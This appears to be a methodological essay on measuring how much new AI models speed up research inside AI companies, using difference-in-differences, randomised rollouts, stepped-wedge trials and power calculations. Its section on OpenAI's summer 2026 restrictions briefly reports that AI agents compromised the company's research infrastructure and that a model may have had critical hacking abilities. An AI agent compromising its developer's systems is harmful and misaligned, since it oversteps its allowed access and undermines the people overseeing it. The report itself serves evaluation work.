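### When the early team helps the waiting team

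Interference can also hide part of the gain. Suppose the early team goes from 10 experiments to 15 without taking anyone's chips, and also uses the new model to write better tools for launching experiments. The waiting team adopts the tools and goes from 10 to 12. Comparing the two teams gives an uplift of 1.25 (15 ÷ 12). But both teams would have stayed at 10 without the new model, so the early team's uplift is 1.5. The company's total output rises from 20 experiments to 27, a factor of 1.35.

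The first two-team example had the same proportions, but 1.25 was the right answer because something unrelated to the model had helped both teams. If the help had instead come from someone on the early team using the new model to speed up a shared computing cluster, the right answer would have been 1.5. The output figures are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to find out why the waiting team improved.

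### What the comparison measures

Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, work out what the method estimates if any team can affect any other:

difference-in-differences = effect on early teams − effect on waiting teams

Both effects are relative to a situation in which no team has the new model, and the parallel trends assumption has to hold in that situation. The early team gained 5 experiments in both examples. When it took chips, the other team lost 5 experiments, so the estimate was 5 − (−5) = 10. When it shared its tools, the other team gained 2, so the estimate was 5 − 2 = 3. An estimate of zero could mean that the model did nothing, or that it helped both groups equally.

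Mealli and Viviens apply this to a famous study of the minimum wage. In 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not change its own. Average employment at fast-food restaurants rose by 0.59 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in eastern Pennsylvania. The difference, 2.75, became evidence that the increase had created jobs. But most of it comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, and workers crossing the border for higher pay may have caused some of that fall. The figures are even compatible with the increase having reduced employment in both states.

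It helps to know whether the early teams' access helped or hurt the waiting teams. If it helped them, the estimate is a lower bound on the early teams' gain, and if it hurt them, the estimate is an upper bound. Both effects may occur at once in a company with scarce chips and a lot of shared code, and then the direction is unclear. Even so, if the evaluator is willing to assume that the model had a larger effect on the early teams than on the waiting teams, whether good or bad, the estimate at least has the right sign.

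Early teams also affect one another, so the measured gain depends on how many there are. When chips are scarce, a company can give three early teams out of thirty all the chips they ask for, but it can't do that for all thirty. A small first group will therefore tend to show a larger gain than the company will get from a full rollout.

### Gains that reach every team

A benefit that reaches all teams equally cancels out of the comparison. Suppose the early team and the waiting team each produce 10, and the early team raises its own output to 15 by using the new model. The early team also uses the model to improve shared infrastructure, which multiplies everyone's output by 1.4. The early team then produces 21 and the waiting team 14. The ratio is 1.5, the same as without the infrastructure work, although that work raised the company's output from 25 to 35.

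Gains that also reach teams without the model may be a large part of what a new model contributes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves its models to customers, cutting serving costs by 20 percent. If some of the chips saved went to research, every team could have benefited, whether or not it used Sol. The 800 fixes that Claude made at Anthropic in April 2026 could also have helped anyone who had been running into the errors it fixed. Better training data takes longer to help because a new model has to be trained on it first, and the comparison will probably be over by the time that model reaches the teams.

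*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) derives the same result for randomised trials. If treated and untreated people gain equally from others' treatment, the difference between the groups' averages is only the direct effect on the people treated. If only the untreated group gains, the difference shrinks towards zero. If the groups gain by different amounts, the difference can be too high or too low.

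### From a team's uplift to the company's acceleration

A team's uplift can differ from the company's acceleration even without interference. Suppose a new model needs four month-long stages of work, done in sequence by different teams. If one team becomes twice as fast, the project takes three and a half months instead of four, so the company moves only 1.14 times as fast. If the four teams work at the same time and the model needs all their results, doubling one team's speed does not shorten the project unless that team was the slowest.

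Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. It gives code review as one example. Another is that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. It says computing power may matter more as other limits ease.

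Shared computing power widens the gap between the two measures. In the simple formula that Cotra uses, a team's progress is the square root of the product of its research labour and its computing power. Suppose two equal teams each produce 10 units of progress a week, and one gets the new model early, which makes its labour worth 1.5 times as much. If the company allocates chips where they add most to its total progress, which in this formula means in proportion to labour, the early team gets 60 percent of them.

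| | Early team | Waiting team | Company | Early ÷ waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rollout | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Early access, chips move | 13.4 | 8.9 | 22.4 | 1.5 |
| Early access, chips stay put | 12.2 | 10 | 22.2 | 1.22 |
| Both teams have the model | 12.2 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 1 |

If chips move between the teams, the comparison gives 1.5. But once both teams have the model, the company's research is only 1.22 times as fast as before, because the number of chips hasn't changed. If each team keeps its own chips during the study, the comparison gives 1.22, which is the correct speedup for a full rollout.

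The 1.22 figure measures only research speed, not the company's overall AI progress. If research gets Redwood Research's two-thirds weight and training runs grow as before, overall progress is ⅔ × 1.22 + ⅓, or about 1.15 times as fast. An evaluator who mistook the 1.5 from the comparison for the company's overall acceleration would therefore report a gain of 50 percent instead of 15 percent.

The square root formula assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power and the chips are already fully used, the same 60:40 split gives outputs of 12 and 8. The ratio is still 1.5, but the company gains nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the first, the two are strong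 substitutes. In the second, which allows for experiments having to grow along with the largest training runs, extra labour adds almost nothing without more chips. Both estimates use limited data on research computing and wages. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still considers it unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way.

A team's uplift can also be smaller than the company's gain, as it was with the shared infrastructure, so the evaluator can't treat the team's uplift as an upper limit on acceleration either.

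### OpenAI's restrictions in summer 2026

OpenAI has published some evidence of how readily computing power moves inside an AI company. After AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI restored its training system with much tighter restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. On 7 August, the company began requiring more secure research environments for work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

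In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the number allocated to other classes rose by 17.2 percent. The rise offset about 85 percent of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed. For every 100 chips, Astra-class work went from about 25 to 10 and other work from about 75 to 88, so the total fell by about 2.

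These limits applied to training and experiments involving Astra, and not to researchers' use of Astra as an assistant. The figures are therefore evidence that one use of chips replaced another, and say nothing about Astra's uplift. (Use as an assistant had its own conditions: from 7 August, for example, OpenAI required monitoring of all use of Astra with tools.)

The figures are fairly good but narrow evidence of substitution. They cover one week and only the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, with no comparison group. OpenAI describes the pattern as "consistent with substitution" and adds that, anecdotally, researchers found other uses for the chips, but it does not say which teams gained or lost them. The chips also moved because one kind of work had to stop, whereas in a rollout they would move because an early team wanted more. Still, if researchers can put most of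 the freed chips to other uses within a week, an evaluator shouldn't assume that each team's share will stay the same through a six-week study.

The restrictions also show how the effects of a company's priorities can be confused with the effects of access to a model. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. If its safety teams had also been the first to get a new assistant that month, comparing them with other teams would have measured the combined effect of the assistant and their earlier move.

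### Giving the model to whole groups

An evaluator can reduce interference by grouping teams that share a cluster, a codebase and reviewers, and giving the whole group the model on the same day. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes a similar approach for experiments on social networks, where researchers choose a group of users with few links to anyone outside it. The measurement then includes the teams' effects on one another, which helps if the company wants to know what a wide rollout would do.

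Assigning the model to whole groups of teams makes the estimate less precise. Suppose there are twenty teams in four groups of five, and the company gives the model to two of the groups. If changes in output have a correlation of 0.3 between teams in the same group, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, times what it would be if the teams were independent. The twenty teams then provide about as much information as nine independent teams. With only two groups that have the model and two that don't, the uncertainty is also hard to estimate.

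Limiting the comparison to waiting teams that are isolated from the early teams can also make parallel trends less believable. The assumption is most believable for teams that do similar work, but those teams are also the most likely to share chips and code. A robotics team on its own cluster may be free from interference, but it may be a poor guide to how a language-model team would have progressed without the new model.

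If some waiting teams are isolated and others are not, the evaluator can compare the two groups. If the isolated teams stay at 10 experiments while those that share a cluster with the early teams fall to 5, competition for chips is the likely cause.

### Fixing computing budgets

The evaluator can also ask the company to fix each team's computing budget throughout the study. Liu and colleagues similarly split each advertiser's budget so that the two groups of users no longer compete for the same money. They report that, on real online marketplaces, their design had up to 30 times the statistical power of the alternatives.

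In the square-root example, fixed budgets reduce the company's output from 22.4 to 22.2, less than 1 percent. The real loss could be much larger if an urgent project has to wait while another team's chips sit idle. The company could allow exceptions for emergencies if someone records them. The budget also has to include the chips that run the new model and its monitoring. Otherwise the early team gets more computing power than its budget allows.

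Fixing each team's share of chips does not prevent effects on waiting teams through reviewers, shared tools or ideas. A company could also reserve reviewers' hours for each team, but forbidding a waiting team from using a better tool for two months would make little sense.

### Varying the share of teams with access

If the company can't prevent interference, the evaluator can try to measure it. In a two-stage design, the company first randomly decides what share of each group will get the model, then randomly picks the teams that get it. Suppose a quarter of the teams have the model in some groups and three quarters have it in others. If waiting teams produce 9.5 experiments in the first kind of group and 8.5 in the second, the early teams are reducing the waiting teams' output. An ordinary rollout can't show this directly because it has only one share at any one time.

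*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) uses a rollout to estimate the effect of treating everyone compared with treating no one, without needing to know who affects whom. The evaluator gives access to growing random subsets of teams, plots average output against the share of teams with access, fits a curve and extends it to 100 percent. A straight line is enough if each team's access changes other teams' output by a fixed amount. If the effects also depend on pairs of teams both having access, the curve must be quadratic.

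For example, suppose average output across all teams is 10 experiments when no team has the model, 10.4 when a quarter of them do and 10.6 when half do. A straight line through the first two points predicts 11.6 at full access. A quadratic through all three gives only 10.4, because it allows for gains that shrink as more teams compete for the same chips. The quadratic is very sensitive to noise. If each of the three averages has an independent standard error of 0.1, the estimated effect of full access is 0.4 with a standard error of about 1. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) finds that combining the rollout with well-chosen clusters may improve the estimate.

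With a few dozen research teams, the extrapolation is probably too noisy to be much use. Comparing waiting teams across groups where different shares of teams have the model is less ambitious but more practical.

### Recording transfers and company-wide output

Recording transfers is the easiest remedy, and the company can do it in any rollout. For each week, the evaluator notes how many chips each team used, which team they belonged to, which teams adopted tools from an early team, and how long code waited for review. In the first example, the evaluator would see from these records that half of the waiting team's computing power had gone to the early team.

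The records alone don't give a corrected uplift. Dividing experiments by chips would give both teams in that example the same rate, which is right if the new model only helped one team use more chips. But a model can also help researchers get the same answer from a smaller experiment, and then the number of experiments per chip could rise without any more research getting done. Findings are harder to trace than chips. If someone on an early team mentions over lunch that an idea doesn't work, a waiting team may save a week of work without any record showing why.

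The evaluator should therefore also track the company's total output. If the early teams gain 5 experiments and the total doesn't rise, the gain has probably come from other teams. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies track how they divide their computing power between uses, how many researchers they employ and what share of research spending goes on capital. These figures would help explain a change in the total.

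A company-wide total has no comparison group, so the evaluator has to judge how much it would have changed anyway, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic. Mealli and Viviens show how to do this with explicit limits. Suppose the evaluator believes that without the new model neither team's output would have changed by more than 1 experiment a week. The early team went from 10 to 15, so the model raised its output by 4 to 6. The waiting team went from 10 to 5, so the model lowered its output by 4 to 6. The effect on the company is therefore between a loss of 2 and a gain of 2 experiments a week. This method doesn't assume parallel trends, but the limit of 1 is a judgement that is hard to defend at a company adding chips and staff every month.

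## Randomising the order of access

A developer that plans to give a new model to some teams before others can choose at random which teams wait. This makes the rollout an experiment, even though everyone keeps using AI throughout and has the new model by the end. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought phased rollouts were underused for this purpose. Companies often can't give a new technology to everybody at once anyway, so randomising the order adds little work.

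### Holding the draw

Suppose a company has 24 research teams and wants all of them to have a new model within two months. It could proceed as follows:

1. Exempt the teams that can't take part. Two safety teams have to test the model first, one team is about to finish a training run, and one works on a cluster that the security lead hasn't approved. These four get the model whenever it suits the company, and the evaluator leaves them out of the study.
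2. Sort the other 20 teams into ten pairs that are as alike as possible in size, type of research and recent output.
3. Write down the start dates, the measure of output, the weeks to compare and the method of calculation, and give a dated copy to someone outside the research teams.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. The winner gets the model on 1 March and the other team on 12 April.
5. Keep to both dates.

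The company has to settle the exemptions before the draw, because a manager whose team is assigned later access may claim an urgent deadline to get one. The study's result applies only to the 20 teams in the draw. Teams that share chips or code can enter the draw as a single unit. Pairing similar teams helps because chance can easily produce unbalanced groups when there are only 20 teams. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) recommend matched or stratified draws for small trials for this reason in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*

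The lottery removes the bias from managers choosing the early teams. A team that is about to speed up is as likely to get access late as early, so the parallel trends assumption holds on average, in both levels and ratios. Any one draw can still favour one group by chance, but the confidence interval accounts for this.

Randomising does not prevent an early team from taking a waiting team's chips, or people from putting off work until the model arrives. The comparison also lasts only six weeks, and it measures the new model's uplift over the old model, not the total uplift from using AI.

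### Stepped-wedge trials

In medicine, a trial that randomises the order of a rollout is called a stepped-wedge trial. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes the design as most relevant when researchers expect a treatment to do more good than harm, or when they can't give it to everyone at once. Both conditions usually hold when a company rolls out a new AI model internally.

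*Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw, 2019) illustrates the design with a Canadian trial in six family medicine practices. The trial tested a new procedure in which reception staff encouraged patients to register as organ donors. No practice used it for the first two weeks. Then every two weeks another practice, chosen at random, started using it. By the end of week 14, all six were using it.

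A company with 20 teams could do the same with four groups of five:

| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–8 | Weeks 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

Most of the output with the new model comes from later weeks, so anything else that speeds up research over those ten weeks will make the new model look better unless the analysis adjusts for time. *Bias and inference from misspecified mixed‐effect models in stepped wedge trial analysis* (Thompson, Fielding and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard statistical model, which is close to the usual regression for staggered start dates but treats the groups' own levels as random draws from a normal distribution. It combines comparisons between groups in the same weeks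 with comparisons of one group before and after its start date. Only the same-week comparisons rest directly on the lottery. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) reports a recommendation to publish the same-week comparisons separately, next to the statistical model's overall estimate. It also advises relying mainly on data from the weeks when some groups have the treatment and others don't.

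Like that regression, the standard model assumes that the effect is constant from the first day. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a trial commonly needs 1.5 to 3 times as large a sample if it drops that assumption and estimates a separate effect for each period since the start, even if the effect is in fact constant.

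Effects soon after the start are much easier to measure than later ones. In one of their designs with eight start dates, measuring the effect in the first period after the start required 6 people per group in each period, and measuring it in the sixth required 36, because few groups reach their sixth period of treatment while others are still waiting for it. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, point out that the effect may also depend on the calendar date. In a rollout, this would happen if the developer released a better snapshot to everyone halfway through.

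For measurement alone, a company would usually do better with two waves than with four. Suppose ten teams start in week 3 and the other ten in week 9. The total wait is 60 team-weeks (10 × 6), the same as in the four-step rollout (5 × 2 + 5 × 4 + 5 × 6). But the evaluator can compare ten teams with ten for all six weeks, whereas the four-step rollout compares five with fifteen in weeks 3–4 and fifteen with five in weeks 7–8. A five–fifteen split gives only three quarters as much information as an even one. Four steps make sense if the company can only set up five teams at a time.

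### Using output from before the rollout

Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole gap that existed between the groups before anyone had the new model. After a lottery, that gap is pure luck, and some of it would have disappeared anyway. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, therefore subtract only part of it. For two groups and two periods, their estimator is

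estimate = (early − waiting, after access) − β × (early − waiting, before access)

This is difference-in-differences when β = 1 and a plain comparison of output after the rollout when β = 0. Suppose the early teams average 22 experiments before the rollout and 30 after it, and the waiting teams average 20 and 24. The estimate is then 6 − 2β, which is 4 for difference-in-differences, 6 for the plain comparison, and 5 when β = 0.5.

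Roth and Sant'Anna prove that if the order is random and nobody changes their work in anticipation, every value of β gives the right answer on average over all possible draws. The evaluator can therefore use the value with the least noise, which is roughly the share of a team's head start that tends to persist. The evaluator can estimate this share from the data. A share below 1 biases difference-in-differences when managers choose the early teams on past output, but after a lottery it only makes the estimate noisier than necessary.

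If the correlation between a team's earlier and later output is 0.5, and output has the same variance in both periods, the best β is 0.5. The estimate's variance is then 25 percent lower than with β at 0 or 1, the same reduction as from adding a third more teams. With several start dates, the method estimates a separate β for each of the earlier gaps. The estimators by Callaway and Sant'Anna and by Abraham and Sun are special cases with β set to 1.

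The gain can be much larger. Roth and Sant'Anna reanalysed a training programme that the Chicago police department had given to officers in random order. Their standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. They found no significant effect on complaints against officers, but could rule out a fall of more than 13 percent. The earlier analysis could rule out only a fall of more than 33 percent.

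The proof that the estimated weights work well applies to large samples, and a company has far fewer research teams than Chicago has police officers. In simulations with as few as 25 members in each group, the estimator was never more than 2 percent noisier than the simpler methods. With even smaller groups, such as ten teams each, it is safer to use one earlier average per team than many separate weeks. If managers chose the order, the method is no longer justified, though difference-in-differences may still be valid.

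### How large an effect 20 teams can reveal

Suppose there are ten early and ten waiting teams, and the change in a team's log output over the study has a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the estimated effect is 0.25 × √(2/10), or about 0.11. For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That is 0.31 in logs, or 37 percent. (With so few teams, an exact calculation gives 39 percent.)

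Few new models are likely to improve that much on their predecessors. The study would detect a 25 percent gain about half the time and a 20 percent gain a little over a third of the time. An estimate would have to be about 25 percent or more to be statistically significant, so a developer that published only significant gains would always overstate a true gain of 20 percent.

| Design | Standard error (logs) | Smallest effect detected 80% of the time |
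|---|---|---|
| 10 early and 10 waiting teams | 0.112 | 37% |
| 24 weeks of earlier data instead of 6 | 0.088 | 28% |
| 20 early and 20 waiting teams | 0.079 | 25% |
| Lottery among people within teams | 0.073 | 23% |
| 40 early and 40 waiting teams | 0.056 | 17% |
| Four releases pooled, 10 and 10 teams each | 0.056 | 17% |

Adding teams improves precision slowly, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of teams. Detecting a gain of 20 percent takes about 30 teams in each group. Detecting a gain of 10 percent takes about 108 in each group, and no AI company is likely to have 216 comparable research teams in total.

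Longer baselines take little extra work if the records already exist. The 28 percent in the table assumes that the study lasts six weeks and that a team's output varies independently from week to week around a stable level. Even an endless baseline would lower the threshold only to 25 percent, because the six weeks after access would be just as noisy. In one stepped-wedge design with a 70 percent chance of detecting the effect, Kenny and colleagues found that three extra periods at the start raised that chance by about 18 percent, while extra periods at the end added little. A longer baseline helps less if the groups' usual levels drift over time, as they will when a team changes projects.

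A lottery among people gives the evaluator more units to compare. The calculation in the table assumes teams of eight, a standard deviation of 0.5 in the change of each person's log output, and a correlation of 0.14 between teammates, which give the same standard deviation of 0.25 for a whole team. If half of each team gets the model, anything that affects the whole team cancels out. But teammates share code and talk all day, so leakage and interference will be much worse, and it is often unclear which of them produced a result. Lotteries among people suit work that people do separately, such as fixing bugs.

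Pooling results across releases is probably the most practical improvement. If a company draws a new random order of access for each of four releases, the standard error of the average effect is half that of a single study. An average uplift of 1.15 per release would then have a 95 percent interval of about 1.03 to 1.28. The product of the four uplifts, 1.75, would be much less certain, with an interval of about 1.13 to 2.71. Pooling is therefore a good way to learn whether new models usually speed up research, but it gives only a rough estimate of the total speedup.

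### Permutation tests

Standard significance formulas can fail when there are few teams. *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* simulated small stepped-wedge trials with yes-or-no outcomes and found that none of the common methods both avoided bias and kept false positives at 5 percent. A permutation test avoids the problem by comparing the estimated effect with the estimates obtained under other orders the lottery could have produced.

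Suppose three early teams gain 8, 6 and 5 experiments a week and three waiting teams gain 4, 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is 4. If the model had no effect on any team, each team would have gained the same amount whatever the draw, so the evaluator can calculate the difference for all 20 ways of choosing three early teams from six. Only the actual draw gives a difference of 4, and only swapping the two groups gives −4. A difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance in 2 of the 20 draws, so the p-value is 0.10.

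Three teams in each group are too few for any result to be significant at the 5 percent level, even this one, in which every early team gained more than every waiting team. If the company tosses a coin to choose the early team in each pair, the test must swap teams only within pairs. Five pairs allow 32 draws, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. Six pairs lower it to 0.03, and ten pairs allow 1,024 draws, which is plenty.

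The null hypothesis of the basic test is that the model affected no team. A model that helped some teams and slowed others could therefore give a low p-value even if its average effect were zero. Roth and Sant'Anna recommend dividing the estimate by its standard error in every draw. With many teams, this also makes the test valid for the hypothesis that the average effect is zero.

*An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI* reports a stepped-wedge trial in Burkina Faso that introduced, district by district, an electronic tool for diagnosing sick children. The researchers analysed each step as a separate small trial, using one average per district, then combined the steps and ran a permutation test. Some districts became "contaminated" while waiting for the tool. The main analysis still counted them as waiting, and a secondary analysis left them out for that period. An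 evaluator can treat a team that gets a new model early the same way, counting it as still waiting in the main analysis because dropping it would undo part of the randomisation.

### A company that randomised the date of access

One large company has already randomised the dates on which its programmers got access to an AI tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses experiments with GitHub Copilot at this company, an anonymous Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer, and at Microsoft and Accenture. Microsoft and Accenture compared people who had access with people who didn't. The manufacturer invited new teams every week in September and October 2023, and some teams got access six weeks before others.

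| Company | Developers | Method | Gain in weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Access or none, by person or by team | 27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | Access or none, by person | 17.9% | 18.7 |
| Anonymous company | 3,054 | Date of access, by team | 54.0% | 42.6 |
| All three combined | 5,120 | | 26.1% | 10.3 |

(The gains are for people who used Copilot. After exclusions, the analysis covers 4,867 developers.)

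The Copilot of 2022 and 2023 mostly completed lines of code, so these gains are no guide to what a model does for researchers in late 2026. The precision of the estimates is more useful. The anonymous company had by far the most developers, yet the 95 percent interval for its result runs from a loss of about 30 percent to a gain of about 138 percent. The combined estimate weights each result by its precision, so this one gets only about 6 percent of the weight.

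Several features of the rollout explain this. The groups' access differed for at most six weeks, and the number of teams still waiting fell each week. The company assigned whole teams, and many people never tried the tool. Developers completed no pull requests in about two thirds of the weeks. An AI company with a few dozen teams would need a longer gap between start dates or a much steadier measure.

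Cui and colleagues also used ordinary difference-in-differences to estimate the gain based on when each developer chose to adopt the tool. The estimates were 7.6 percent at Microsoft, 52.7 percent at Accenture and 1.7 percent at the anonymous company. These are lower than the experimental estimates at two companies and higher at the third, but the experimental estimates are too noisy to show whether any of the differences is real. With more precise experimental estimates, this comparison could show how much self-selection matters.

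The experiments also show that it is hard to make people wait for access. According to the appendix by Cui and colleagues, the anonymous company staggered access because the coordinator couldn't persuade managers to postpone Copilot long enough for a separate control group. Microsoft's experiment ended early because developers in the control group asked for the tool.

### What the waiting costs

Suppose a company would normally give the second ten teams the model after two weeks, but makes them wait six weeks for the study. If the model raises output by 20 percent, those ten teams lose 20 percent of four weeks' work, or 8 team-weeks. A 20-team lab has 1,040 team-weeks in a year, so the loss is just under 0.8 percent. The whole lab could make it up in a little over two days once everyone has the model.

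Withholding all AI would reduce output far more. If the old model already makes teams 2.4 times as productive as they would be with no AI, ten teams working without AI for four weeks would lose about 31 team-weeks of work, even if everyone agreed to it.

If the company has to stagger access anyway and adds no extra delay, the only drawback of a lottery is that it may give early access to teams that benefit less. In the earlier example of ten teams, the model raises the output of four coding teams by 30 percent and that of the other six by 5 percent. Giving four early places to the coding teams for four weeks gains 4.8 team-weeks, while a lottery gains 2.4 on average. The company could avoid most of this loss by exempting the coding teams from the lottery, but the study then couldn't measure the model's effect on them.

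Competitive pressure is still a serious objection. Managers who believe they are in a close race may refuse to lose even two days, and the more useful the model is, the more work is lost by delaying access. At a gain of 60 percent, the four extra weeks would mean 24 team-weeks of lost work. An effect that large would probably show up sooner, so the plan can include an interim check, when the evaluator stops the study if the effect is clear. The evaluator has to set the date and the threshold in advance, because checking every week until something looks significant produces false positives.

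People who lose the draw may resent it and work less, or work harder to show they can keep up. The company can't prevent this by hiding the assignment, because people will know which model they have. It could promise that those who lose will go first next time. That order would still be random because the original draw determines it, but the two groups would start the next study with different amounts of practice on the previous model. A new draw would avoid this difference on average, so it is better if people will accept the risk of waiting twice.

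Resentment also makes leakage more likely. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. In a company, their admissions would help correct the usage figures.

The next model may arrive before the study is over. Four new frontier models came out during an eight-week trial in which novices did laboratory biology with and without AI. In lessons from the trial published by METR, one researcher proposes a separate series of thorough trials, perhaps two a year, alongside quick tests of each model. A developer could likewise randomise only some of its rollouts, choosing models it doesn't expect to replace within two months.

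A public release can also cut the waiting period short, because waiting teams can then get the model from outside the company. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. Models that stay inside the company would leave more time for a study.

Security rules have to take precedence over the draw. If the security lead finds a problem with an early team's cluster in week 2, the team loses access to the model. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues warn that a random order can be hard to keep to even in medical trials. The evaluator can still count the team in the early group and report the override, but counting it this way will usually make the estimate too low. If security staff override half the draw, the order is no longer effectively random, and the evaluator has to go back to checking trends.

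### What a developer should publish

Outsiders can't check a figure such as "the new model made our researchers 20 percent faster" without knowing how the developer got it. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that from developers' published model documentation it is often impossible to tell whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Medical researchers have a reporting standard for stepped-wedge trials, which Hemming and colleagues summarise. It asks for a diagram of the design, an account of how the analysis adjusts for time, and any sign that the treatment changed or reached people who were supposed to be waiting. For a model rollout, a developer should publish:

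- How many teams it considered, how many it exempted and why, and how it paired the rest.
- Who held the draw and how, with a copy of the plan and proof of the date on which it was written.
- When staff first heard about the model, when each group was due to get it and when it did, and any change of version in between.
- Which old model and tools the waiting teams used.
- What share of people in each group used the new model, week by week.
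- Each group's average output before and after access. An index that starts at 100 would protect confidential figures.
- The estimate for the teams as drawn, with its confidence interval and the p-value from a permutation test.
- Every override, and the estimate with and without the teams concerned.
- How many chips each group used, and what happened to the company's total output.

A reader can use the averages for each group to recalculate the effect in levels and in ratios. The figures on chips help show whether the early teams gained by using chips that the waiting teams would otherwise have had. Most of this information would reveal little to a competitor, and an outside auditor could check the rest in confidence.

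The plan needs a date because a developer could otherwise try several measures and publish the most convenient one. None of the Copilot experiments had a public plan beforehand. Their entry in a public trial registry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from October 2024, after all of them had ended.

A developer should also list every randomised rollout it starts, including those it abandons. Accenture abandoned an earlier Copilot experiment after laying off 42 percent of the participants. The experiment's data are poor, but they suggest a 39 percent fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Cui and colleagues report the experiment in an appendix, and including it lowers their combined estimate from 26 to 21 percent.
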